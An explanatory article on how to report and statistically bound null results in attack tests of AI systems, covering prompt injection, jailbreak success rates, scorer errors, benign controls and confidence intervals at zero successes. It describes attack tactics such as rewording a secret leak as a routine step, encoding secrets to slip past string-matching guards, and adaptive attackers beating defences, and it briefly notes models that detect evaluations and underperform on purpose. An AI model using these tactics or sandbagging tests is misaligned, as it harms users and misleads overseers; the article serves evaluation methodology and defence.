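# Reporting null results in adversarial robustness tests of AI systems

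## What counts as a null result in an attack test

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps behaving as its makers intend while someone deliberately tries to make it misbehave. Researchers measure it by attacking the system themselves and counting how often they succeed. An attack test has a null result when no attempt succeeds, or when attempts succeed no more often than the same misbehaviour occurs in runs without an attack.

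The second half of that definition is needed because models also misbehave when no one is attacking them. An assistant that reveals a password while summarising a harmless web page would probably do the same on a malicious one, and that leak should not count as a successful attack. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, therefore ran each attack as a pair, with one clean page and one poisoned page, and counted a success only when the assistant kept the secret on the clean page and leaked it on the poisoned one. The clean run is a benign control, which matches the attack run in everything except the malicious content. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of programs that detect such attacks, instead subtracts the rate found on benign documents from the rate found under attack.

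### The attacks and their vocabulary

A jailbreak is a request that a user has reworded or otherwise transformed so that a model complies with something it would normally refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) confirmed more than 15,000 such planted instructions on the public internet. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), says the weakness exists because the technology has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has altered, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model processing it makes a mistake. Such images can also mislead agents,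 which are language models that can use tools, for instance to send email or click through a website. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, cites a doctored product photo that led agents to order that product over others.

Every attack test assumes a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks along these lines, according to the OECD's summary. A null result applies only to attacks the threat model covers. For example, *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. The attacker can write anything into one document or one tool output and query the agent any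 number of times, but cannot see the model's internals or change the user's request. The threat model excludes attacks that use images, and the defence does not protect against them, so a null result for planted text is not evidence that the system resists doctored pictures.

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts, under a stated success criterion. The scorer, which may be a rule, a program, another model or a person, decides whether an attempt met that criterion. The trial unit is whatever counts as one attempt, whether a prompt, a single response, a scenario or a whole campaign of attacks. The choice of trial unit can greatly change the success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 160 unmodified requests to the chat model Llama 2 7B, drew 50 highly random responses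 to each, and counted a request as a success if any of the 50 complied. The rate was 83%, whereas an earlier study using the same requests, with one response each and a somewhat different scorer, had reported 31%.

The target is the model or system under attack, including its tools and safeguards. Rahman and Kim found that GPT-4o, reached through OpenAI's developer interface, leaked a planted secret in every run of their strongest wordings. On the ChatGPT product, they got no leaks in 48 valid trials. They could not see inside the product and declined to guess why. This null result does not show that the model itself resisted the attack, since the product may have safeguards that the developer interface lacks.

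Attackers often develop an attack on one model, the source model, and then try it on another. Success on any other target is called transfer.

### Fifty attempts, no successes

Suppose a research team develops a prompt injection that works against model A and wants to know whether model B has the same weakness. The team runs B as an assistant in one test environment, a simulated mailbox, and replays the attack in 5 wordings with 10 runs of each. The attack succeeds if B forwards a dummy confidential file to an outside address, and a program checks the outgoing mail for the file. B never forwards it, so the result is 0 successes in 50 runs.

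This example is hypothetical, but the design is common. Model A is the source model, B is the target, and the team found no transfer. The attack was static, meaning that the team chose it before the test and did not adjust it to B. In an adaptive attack, the team would have studied B's responses or defences and revised its wordings. The team counted each run as one trial. Somebody who regards ten runs of one wording as repeats of a single attempt might object that the team made only five attempts, one for each wording.

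*CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence that works on a model's internal activations, reports a test using replayed attacks that people had tuned against other models. About 7% of the attacks succeeded against an undefended target, but much of this apparent resistance came from the test environment. The scenario included two warnings against following injected instructions, and when the researchers removed both, the success rate rose to 25%. They also point out that replaying an attack adapted to another model is different from adapting one live to the model being tested.

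### Three claims that rest on a zero

After 0 successes in 50 attempts, the team could write "these attempts failed", "attacks of this kind rarely succeed", or "the system is robust". Chouldechova and colleagues draw a similar distinction between descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims, using a clinical trial as an example. The statement that more of the treated patients survived is descriptive. The claim that patients like them would survive more often is inferential because it extends to a wider population. The claim that the treatment is better is evaluative, and it also depends on whether survival was the right thing to measure and on matters such as side effects and cost.

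Testers can report that their attempts failed if the test worked and the scorer was correct. To claim that attacks of this kind rarely succeed, they must also define the kind and make attempts that represent it. If those attempts are also independent, probability theory gives an upper bound on the success rate. But five wordings by one team are not obviously a sample of any wider set of attacks, and the bound doesn't cover wordings the team would never have thought of.

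"The system is robust" is a claim that covers attackers and situations outside the test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that finding no failures cannot support such a claim on its own. If a system fails only on a small region of possible inputs, and the test almost never samples that region but real use draws from it nearly all the time, the test can find no failures while the system fails constantly in deployment. Running the same test for longer does not solve this, because the claim needs an assumption that links test inputs to deployment inputs. The problem is worse for security than for ordinary reliability because attackers search for the inputs that cause failures. Kaur does not dismiss clean results, since even one of modest size is substantial evidence against failures that would be fairly common if they existed at all, provided the claim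 stays within what the test sampled.

### Seven explanations of the same zero

Even the modest claims fail if the zero came about for the wrong reason. The 0-of-50 result fits at least seven different stories.

| Explanation | What happened in the mailbox | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Robust target | B read the planted instruction and would not follow it in other wordings either | New attackers adapt to B and still fail |
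| Chance | B follows such instructions now and then, but not in these 50 runs | More independent attempts, with an upper bound on the rate |
| Weak attack | The five wordings suited A, and a better one would have worked on B | A positive control (the same attack on a target known to be vulnerable), then stronger attacks |
| Broken set-up | The malicious email never reached B, or B had no means of forwarding a file | Logs of what B received, and a rehearsal of the forbidden action |
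| Scorer that misses successes | B forwarded the file and the program overlooked it | People label a sample of outputs, and the team tries the scorer on known successes |
| Agent that does no work | B did nothing with the mailbox, legitimate tasks included | A measure of legitimate work completed |
| Suspicion of a test | B treated the mailbox as artificial and behaved with unusual care | Runs that B cannot easily tell from real use |

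Robustness is the hardest of these to show directly, unless the system's design explains why no attack succeeded. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) hide all untrusted text from the agent, which can only ask a separate model questions about it and receive answers such as a number or "yes". No attack took control of the agent in their test, but the argument that none could depends much more on this design than on the test result. It also depends on content being labelled correctly. When the researchers deliberately marked one untrusted element as trusted, attacks succeeded about 6% of the time.

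Weak attacks have produced success rates of 0% against models that stronger attacks then compromised. Rahman and Kim tried ten classes of openly worded injection on GPT-4o, with 20 trials of each, and none of the 200 trials succeeded. When they recast the same leak as a routine technical step, two of their seven new versions worked every time. Zhang and colleagues tested their defence against seven fixed attack templates, and it held the attack success rate at 0% for five of ten models on one benchmark. Automated attackers that could adapt to the defence then raised the rate to 17.8% for GPT-5.4 mini and 10.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, two of those five.

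A faulty set-up is easy to mistake for a weak attack, and a test can have both. By 2026, according to Nikolić and colleagues, the original *WASP* attacks "no longer succeed against recent models". But the agent in those tests could also finish its legitimate task, posting a comment, without reading the text that contained the injection. Nikolić and colleagues changed the task so that the agent had to read that text, and they also strengthened the attacks. After these changes, 17% of the attacks succeeded against undefended Claude Sonnet 4. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much of the earlier resistance was real.

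Checking delivery helps, up to a point. In *GRAD* (2026), which proposes another defence for agents, one direct attack failed in all 68 confirmation runs. The accompanying notes correctly state that verified delivery shows that the malicious text reached the model, but not whether the text was an effective attack. Delivery can also fail for ordinary technical reasons. Khodayari and colleagues fed web pages containing injections to 13 models in several formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and in only 0.2% on the raw server response. The lower rate is not clear evidence of resistance, because 25.8% of the raw-response runs ended in errors, against 0.7% for plain text, as the pages were too long for some of the models.

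Scorers can miss many successful attacks. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared three general-purpose chat models as scorers and found that they caught between 6% and 65% of the successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier findings that small changes in the style of a response can substantially increase the number of misses. Sometimes a scorer cannot tell whether an attack succeeded. *SearchInject* (2026), a study of injections that reach a model through search results, reports no confirmed successes among 1,248 judgments, but 48 of those judgments remain unresolved, so it does not claim a zero success rate. It also does not estimate how much its defence helped, because no successes were confirmed without the defence either.

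An agent can be safe only because it is too incapable to complete an attacker's task, and nobody wants that kind of safety. Evtimov and colleagues measured how often web agents began to follow an injected instruction and how often they completed the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, agents began in 16% to 86% of cases and finished in 0% to 17%. The published version of their paper, *WASP*, calls this "security by incompetence". *AgentDojo* (2024), an earlier benchmark for agents with tools, had already noted that models that do little useful work often fail at the attacker's task even after they start following the injection. This protection will probably weaken as models improve.

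A model may also fail to act because it is cautious or because its input never reaches it, and Zhang and colleagues found both. Under its default instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero, but the logs showed that it often put off financial actions whose details were unclear, so they told it that it had enough information to act. In a separate test with long documents, the same model had 0% attack success whether it received the documents as text, as one tall image or as a series of page images. It completed 90%, 14% and 99% of legitimate tasks, respectively. The developer's interface had rejected many of the tall images before they reached the model. Attack success rates alone don't show this difference, which is why *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, recommends publishing task performance alongside attack outcomes.

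The most awkward explanation for a null result is that the model suspected a test, because the usual remedies do little against this. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations that they detect. If B adopts one cautious policy as soon as it infers that the mailbox is a test, all 50 runs reflect that policy, and the team would learn little from another 500 about how B behaves when it believes the mail is real. A positive control may also mislead the team. If the attack works on a reference model that shows no such caution, the team would overestimate how much the attack's failure on B reveals.

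## Probability theory: what zero successes in n attempts rule out

Of the possible explanations for the team's 0 successes in 50 attempts, probability theory alone can assess only chance. Suppose the attack was competent, the email arrived and the scorer worked. If Model B follows such an instruction 1% of the time, all 50 attempts would still fail in about 60% of tests. At a rate of 5%, all 50 would fail in about 8% of tests, and at 10%, in only about 1 in 200. The result is therefore strong evidence against a high success rate but almost no evidence against a very low one.

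### The exact bound and the rule of three

Let p be the rate at which single attempts succeed, and n the number of attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, then all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as p grows, so at some value of p a clean run has a chance of exactly 5%:

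(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 attempts, the bound is 5.8%. If B's true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would produce zero successes. The 5% threshold is a convention, and a stricter tester could use 1%, which raises the bound to 8.8%.

Most people who use this bound know it as the "rule of three". Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. This approximation is always slightly higher than the exact value, so it is conservative. For 50 attempts it gives 6%.

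The rule of three became widely known through a medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of its examples, about a dye that radiologists inject before taking images. The old dye caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in 167. The rule puts the upper bound on the new dye's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, so those 167 patients could not show that the new dye was as safe.

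Surgeons had the same problem with keyhole operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. They caution that a small series has a higher bound than a large one, but this does not mean that its true risk was higher. The same applies to attack tests. If one lab reports 0 successes in 50 attempts and another reports 0 in 520, the bounds differ about tenfold, but the results don't show which system is safer.

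### Why the textbook interval collapses

The interval that most introductory courses teach would have given the team a very different answer. It starts from the observed rate, x successes divided by n attempts, and uses the normal distribution to put a margin on either side:

x/n ± z × √[(x/n)(1 − x/n)/n]

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When x = 0, the expression under the root is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this would mean that 50 failed attempts, or even three, prove the attack can never work. The formula fails because it uses the observed rate to estimate how much results vary from test to test, and a rate of zero implies no variation.

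*Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) observes that the common approximate methods for calculating a confidence interval break down when a clinical study records no adverse events, and that such studies commonly report no interval. The bootstrap doesn't help either, because it draws new samples from the data already collected. If all 50 attempts failed, every new sample will contain only failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the textbook method gave zero-width error bars on two real language model benchmarks, one with 15 questions and one with 20.

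Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate. A 95% interval should have coverage of about 95%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that for any fixed number of attempts, the coverage of the textbook interval falls towards zero as the true rate does. If the true rate is 1%, about 60% of 50-attempt tests have no successes, and each of those tests produces an interval that excludes the true rate. Coverage improves only erratically with more attempts. When the true rate is 0.5%, coverage reaches 94.5% at 591 attempts, then drops to 79.2% at 592.

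### Intervals that work at zero

Three better methods are in common use, and all of them give a sensible upper limit when x = 0.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, or exact interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in n independent attempts at a constant rate. Writing X for that number, the upper end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which

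P(X ≤ x) = 0.025

and the lower end is the value at which P(X ≥ x) = 0.025. Software usually computes both ends from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The upper end is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x), and the lower end is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(x, n − x + 1). With no successes the lower end is 0 by convention, and the first equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025. The upper end is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 7.1% for 50 attempts.

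The two-sided limit is higher than 5.8% because a two-sided interval divides its 5% allowance for error between both ends, while a one-sided limit puts all of it at the upper end. Both numbers are correct, but people often confuse them. Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n the upper limit of "the 95% confidence interval", which holds only for a one-sided interval, while the SciPy code that Bowyer and colleagues print returns the two-sided version. Testers should therefore choose the kind of limit before they see the data and name it in the report. A team that plans a two-sided interval but switches to the lower one-sided limit whenever it gets zero successes can be wrong up to 7.5% of the time while stating an error rate of 5%.

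The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but repairs the fault in the textbook formula. Instead of measuring variation at the observed rate, it asks of each candidate rate p whether the data lie within z standard errors of it, where the standard error is the one that p itself implies. Solving for p gives

[x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

At x = 0 the lower end is 0 and the upper end is

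z²/(n + z²)

With z = 1.96, z² is about 3.84, so the two-sided Wilson limit for 50 attempts is 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%. A one-sided version uses z = 1.645.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the tester believes about p before the test, and updates it with the results. The usual default is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n failures the updated distribution is Beta(1, n + 1), and the rate that it places 95% of its probability below is

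1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

This equals the exact bound for n + 1 attempts, where n is the number the team made. For 50 attempts it is 5.7%, and Winkler and colleagues give 3/(n + 1) as its rule-of-three approximation.

| Upper limit at zero successes | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 200 | n = 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-sided 95%** | | | | |
| Exact | 13.9% | 5.8% | 1.49% | 0.57% |
| Rule of three | 15.0% | 6.0% | 1.50% | 0.58% |
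| Bayesian, uniform prior | 13.3% | 5.7% | 1.48% | 0.57% |
| Wilson | 11.9% | 5.1% | 1.33% | 0.52% |
| **Two-sided 95%, upper end** | | | | |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 16.8% | 7.1% | 1.83% | 0.71% |
| Wilson | 16.1% | 7.1% | 1.88% | 0.73% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 16.1% | 7.0% | 1.82% | 0.71% |
| Textbook normal interval | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Among the usable methods, the choice between a one-sided limit and a two-sided interval affects the result more than the choice of formula does. For 0 successes in 50 attempts, a two-sided Bayesian interval that leaves 2.5% of the probability beyond each end has a lower end of about 0.05%, so it excludes a success rate of zero even though no attempt succeeded. A one-sided upper limit avoids this problem.

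The close agreement between the exact and Bayesian rows depends on the uniform prior, and Winkler and colleagues object to treating that prior as neutral. The uniform prior gives even odds that the success rate is above 50%, which hardly anybody would believe about a rare drug reaction. Other priors that statisticians regard as uninformative lead to different bounds. For 20 trials without an event, the family of priors that Winkler and colleagues examined gives bounds from nearly zero to 13.3%.

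They recommend using a prior that reflects real knowledge. For the new dye, they assumed an average risk equal to the old dye's and a 95% chance that the true risk was below five times that, which lowered the upper limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. This is reasonable for a medical decision when a similar product has a long record, but it suits a published attack test less well. A developer who starts out confident in its own model would report a low limit partly because of that confidence, and readers who do not share it would have to undo the calculation. A developer can still publish such an analysis next to the exact bound, provided it states the prior.

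### How the intervals perform in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated evaluations, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 success rates evenly from the range 0 to 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this five times with different random seeds. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each interval contained the true rate.

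The textbook and bootstrap intervals fell short of their stated coverage. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was worse in smaller datasets. Coverage for Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level at every dataset size. Clopper–Pearson intervals contained the true value more often than stated but were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

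The simulation's design limits what this means for null results. The simulated rates came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, so the Bayesian intervals were bound to be right on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew rates from other distributions. The Bayesian intervals were then somewhat too wide in small samples, but less so as the samples grew.

The other limitation matters more here because attack tests that end in zero mostly concern systems with a true rate below 5%, and only about one in 20 of the simulated systems had a rate that low. In a separate set of runs, the researchers fixed the rate at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the methods behaved in much the same way. By symmetry, a 95% success rate on questions is equivalent to a 5% success rate for attacks, so these runs cover the upper edge of the relevant range. They provide no evidence about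 rates of 1% or 0.1%, so conclusions about those rates have to rely on theory.

### Close on average, or never too low

Statisticians have long disagreed about confidence intervals for discrete data. According to *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001), the traditional definition of a 95% confidence interval requires coverage of at least 95% at every possible value of the true rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval meets that standard but overshoots it, because the number of successes must be a whole number, so the coverage moves in jumps and usually cannot equal 95% exactly.

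Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on guaranteed coverage. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for this waste in interval length and sample size. For 40 attempts or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose prior favours rates near 0 and 1. Agresti and Coull, in a comment printed with Brown and colleagues' article, prefer Wilson for practical work.

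The Wilson interval's coverage is about 95% only on average. Brown and colleagues show that for large n it dips to 83.8% when the true rate is 0.1765/n, which is about 0.35% for a test of 50 attempts. The dip comes from the lower end of the interval. At that rate, 84% of tests have no successes, and the interval then runs from zero to 7.1%, which contains the true rate. In the other tests, at least one attack succeeds and the interval starts just above the true rate. This error makes the system look more vulnerable than it is, so a safety claim does not need protection against it.

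When no attempt succeeds, the two-sided Wilson and exact intervals have nearly the same upper limit. From 46 attempts upwards the Wilson limit is the higher of the two, so switching to it doesn't give the tester a tighter bound. The one-sided limits differ more. For 0 of 50, Wilson gives 5.1% and the exact method gives 5.8%, but a system with a true rate just above 5.1% would produce no successes in 50 attempts 7.2% of the time, more than the 5% error rate the tester has promised. Brown and colleagues warn that one-sided intervals behave differently because the binomial distribution's skew near zero then causes more of the error.

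The exact one-sided bound is therefore the better choice for a safety claim. People rely on such a claim to tell them how high the rate could be, so a limit that is too low can harm them, while one that is slightly too high only requires some extra testing. The extra testing is modest. With no successes, getting the limit down to 5% takes 59 attempts by the exact method and 52 by Wilson. Even Brown and colleagues, who criticize the exact method, use it at zero successes to correct the Jeffreys interval. The interval's upper end is too low there, so they replaced it with the Clopper–Pearson value, 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

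The Wilson interval remains a good choice for other purposes. A researcher plotting success rates for 30 models, some at 40% or 70%, wants intervals that are accurate on average and no wider than necessary.

### How many attempts a given bound takes

A team can also run the calculation backwards and find how many attempts it needs before testing begins. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

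rounded up to a whole number. To bound the success rate at 5% takes 59 attempts with no successes, at 1% takes 299, and at 0.1% takes 2,995. Each tenfold reduction in the bound needs about ten times as many attempts, and no choice of formula gets around that.

Kaur applies this arithmetic to published safety benchmarks. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough for the 1% bound. Using a related calculation based on likelihood ratios, Kaur finds current benchmarks several orders of magnitude too small for rare and catastrophic harms. The simple bound leads to the same conclusion, because limiting the success rate to 1 in 100,000 would take almost 300,000 attempts without a success. That is about three times the 100,000 attempts Kaur uses as an illustrative ceiling on what is feasible.

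These minimum numbers assume zero successes. If the system's true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% the team hopes to demonstrate, there is still a 26% chance that at least one of 299 attempts succeeds. One success raises the exact upper bound to about 1.6%, and the team can no longer claim the 1% bound. (In the 50-attempt mailbox test, one success would have raised the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%.) If the team plans 473 attempts from the start, it can claim the 1% bound after either zero successes or one, and a system with a true rate of 0.1% then passes 92% of the time. The team cannot start with a plan for 299 attempts, see a success, and then decide to extend the test to 473.

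### Attackers who can try again

A bound of 5.8% on a single attempt may sound reassuring, but few attackers stop after one. If an attacker makes k independent attempts, each with success rate p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Substituting the exact bound for p turns this into 1 − 0.05^(k/n), which depends only on the ratio of the attacker's attempts to the testers'. For 0 of 50 and an attacker with 15 tries, it is 1 − 0.05^0.3, or 59%. Twelve tries are enough to pass 50%. An attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did reaches 95%, whatever the size of the test, because the exact bound is the value of p that gives n attempts a 95% chance of at least one success.

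| Attacker's tries | After 0 of 50 | After 0 of 520 | After 0 of 2,995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 0.57% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 26% | 2.8% | 0.50% |
| 15 | 59% | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 95% | 25% | 4.9% |

The percentages are upper bounds on the attacker's chance of at least one success. To bring that bound below 5%, testers need about 58 attempts without a success for every try the attacker gets. That is 877 attempts for 15 tries, and more than 58,000 for an automated attacker with 1,000 tries. Limiting the number of tries, for example by suspending accounts after repeated failures, may give the same protection with less testing if the attacker cannot open new accounts.

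The 59% is a worst case compatible with the data at the 95% level, not a forecast. Under a uniform prior, after n failures in n attempts, the average chance that at least one of k further attempts succeeds is k/(n + k + 1). For 15 further attempts after 0 successes in 50, this is 23%. Anyone estimating the expected damage from attacks should use a figure of this kind, with a prior they can defend.

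Winkler and colleagues give an example in which a cautious estimate of a test's error rate made a baby's risk look lower. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three put the upper bound on the false-positive rate at 0.023%, which gave Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Replacing that bound with the average of a distribution based on expert advice and the same 13,000 results gave her a 5.3% chance.

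The repeated-attempts formula also assumes that p is the same on every try, which is often false for real attacks. If all the requests that Chouldechova and colleagues sent to Llama 2 7B had the same success rate, their 83% success over 50 tries would imply about 3.5% per try. The earlier study's single-try rate was 31%, though with other settings and a different scorer. The gap probably exists because some requests work often and others almost never do. An attacker who keeps repeating a request that almost never works will succeed less often than the formula predicts. One who can switch to a different request, or who learns from each failure, may succeed much more often.

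For the same reason, Bowyer and colleagues treat "at least one success in K tries" as easy to calculate for a single question but harder for a whole benchmark. They suggest a model with several levels, in which each question has its own rate. They say it is unclear how best to build an equivalent interval with non-Bayesian methods.

### The assumptions, and what 95% means

The upper bound of 5.8% rests on three assumptions about the 50 attempts.

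The attempts must be independent. If B always responds to a given wording in the same way, ten runs of that wording provide no more information than one. The test then amounts to zero successes in five attempts, and the upper bound is 45%.

The binomial model also assumes a constant success rate, but the bound is less sensitive to this assumption than to the others. If independent attempts have different rates, the chance that they all fail is never higher than it would be if every attempt had the average rate, so the bound still holds for the average. But an average can hide a serious weakness that an attacker could find and exploit. Suppose that 49 of 50 prompts never work and one works 90% of the time. A test that tries each prompt once has a 10% chance of recording no successes, and the average rate of 1.8% is well within the resulting bound.

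Finally, the team must have fixed the number of attempts, or at least a stopping rule, before it saw any results. If a system's true success rate for attacks is 5.8%, a single batch of 50 attempts has a 5% chance of producing no successes. A team that runs three batches and reports only the one with the fewest successes has a 14% chance of reporting zero. A team also raises its chance of reporting zero if it treats every run with a success as a pilot and starts counting again.

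When all three assumptions hold, the 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. If testers used it on many systems, whatever their true rates, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the tests. The 95% is not the probability that B's rate is below 5.8%, although Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread confidence intervals that way. B's rate is a fixed number, so it is either below the bound or not. To get a probability about B's rate, the team needs a prior. With the uniform prior, it could say that the rate is below 5.7% with 95% probability, but anyone who rejects that prior can reject the statement.

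The 5.8% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of how often the attack works. The data are most compatible with a rate of zero, and become less compatible as the rate rises towards the bound. Calling the system "94.2% robust" would be just as wrong, because the bound covers only attempts like these 50.

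## Controlled experiments with a benign arm: false alarms, scoring errors and blocked work

The upper bound of 5.8% holds only if the scorer worked and Model B was doing its job when the malicious email arrived. The team could test part of this with a benign control, running Model B another 50 times on the same mailbox without the planted instruction.

These runs can expose three problems. B might forward the confidential file without a planted instruction, perhaps because the user's request involves sharing documents. The scorer might record a leak that never happened, for example because a harmless message mentions the file's name. And B might not finish the user's work, or a safeguard might stop it from doing so. Unprompted leaks and scoring errors look identical in the counts, so someone has to read the transcripts to separate them.

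These two errors cannot explain 0 successes in 50 attacks, because both raise the count, but blocked work can. The benign arm's leak count matters for the other kind of null result, in which there are a few apparent successes and the team has to decide whether the attack contributed to them.

### A clean page and a poisoned page

In Rahman and Kim's paired trials, the agent held a dummy secret, and a policy forbade it to reveal the secret to the user or send it anywhere except one trusted host. The user asked for a summary of a web page. The agent then took a single step, either posting data to an address or finishing with a message, and the tools only recorded the requested action without carrying it out. A run counted as a leak if the agent tried to post the secret to any host except the trusted one or included it in its reply. A trial succeeded only if the agent leaked on the poisoned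 page and not on the clean one. The researchers ran 20 trials of each attack on their main models and 10 on the others.

Suppose the agent leaks on clean pages at rate b and on poisoned pages at rate a, and the two runs in a trial are independent. The rule then records a success with probability

(1 − b)a

The attack's actual effect, meaning the amount by which it raises the leak rate, is a − b. The rule exceeds it by

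(1 − b)a − (a − b) = b(1 − a)

which is the probability of the reverse outcome, a leak on the clean page and none on the poisoned one. The rule ignores those trials.

If the agent never leaks on clean pages, b is zero and the two quantities agree. Otherwise the rule tends to overstate the attack's effect. If an agent leaks 20% of the time on both poisoned and clean pages, an attack that has no effect gets a success rate of 16% under the rule. If an agent leaks on every page, the error is the opposite, because no clean run is safe and so every attack scores zero. A team that uses this rule should therefore publish the leak counts for both arms, since a score of zero is reassuring only if the clean arm also has almost no leaks.

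In Rahman and Kim's laboratory, b was probably close to zero, because the task doesn't need the secret and the clean page contains no request for it. They chose such a secret so that its appearance in an outgoing message would be an unambiguous leak, but this leaves the benign arm with little to test. They acknowledge this for a guard that blocks outgoing messages containing the secret, calling its false-positive rate of zero "near-definitional" because the string never occurs in ordinary text. The same is true of a scorer that searches for the string. They suggest that a real test would use an ordinary-language passphrase as the secret, or a secret that the agent may legitimately send to a second host.

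Searching for an exact string can also miss leaks, because an agent may reverse or encode the secret before sending it. GPT-4o could reliably produce five of the six encodings that Rahman and Kim tried. To score attacks that used encodings their guard did not anticipate, they used a scorer that could decode those encodings.

Other researchers score the consequences of an action. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026), a study of fraud against coding agents, counts a hit only if the dangerous action takes effect on the server. It still includes a benign control, with six genuine help pages and no injection, to check the scorer for false positives.

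### Comparing the two arms

Suppose B forwards the file in 3 of 50 attacked runs and in 2 of 50 benign runs. Given five leaks in total, the p-value from Fisher's exact test is the probability that chance alone would divide them between two equal arms at least this unevenly. Five leaks cannot divide more evenly than three and two, so the p-value is 1 and the data provide no evidence that the attack had an effect.

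They do not show that it had none, either. Newcombe's interval for the difference between two rates makes this visible. It combines the Wilson limits of the two arms. If p₁ and p₂ are the observed rates, with lower limits l₁ and l₂ and upper limits u₁ and u₂, the interval runs from

p₁ − p₂ − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²]

to

p₁ − p₂ + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²]

If leaks occur in 3 of 50 attack trials and 2 of 50 benign trials, the observed difference is 2 percentage points. The 95% interval is −8.2 to +12.6 points, so the attack could have raised the leak rate by 12.6 points. Even with no leaks in 50 trials per arm, the interval is −7.1 to +7.1 points.

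Smaller arms leave even more open. Take 20 runs per arm, the number Rahman and Kim used, and a benign arm without a single leak. If four attacked runs leak, the chance that all four leaks would fall in the attack arm by luck is

(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) = 5.3%

Doubling this probability to allow for a difference in either direction gives 10.6%, so the result is not significant at the conventional 5% level. A fifth leak would lower the two-sided value to 4.7%. An attack with a true success rate of 20% produces five or more successes in 20 runs only 37% of the time, so this comparison would usually fail to detect it. "No significant difference from the benign control" is weak evidence of robustness when the arms are this small.

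A small benign arm also gives only a rough estimate of how often the scorer flags harmless behavior. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (2026) paired ten attacks on multi-agent systems with ten benign requests from the same domains, such as requests for aggregate instead of individual records. Two of the benign requests produced no plan. The checker passed the other eight, and the study reports a false-positive rate of 0%. The upper bound for 0 of 8 is 31%. This meets the criterion of at most 40% that the study set in advance, but the result is also consistent with a checker that wrongly flags a quarter of all harmless plans.

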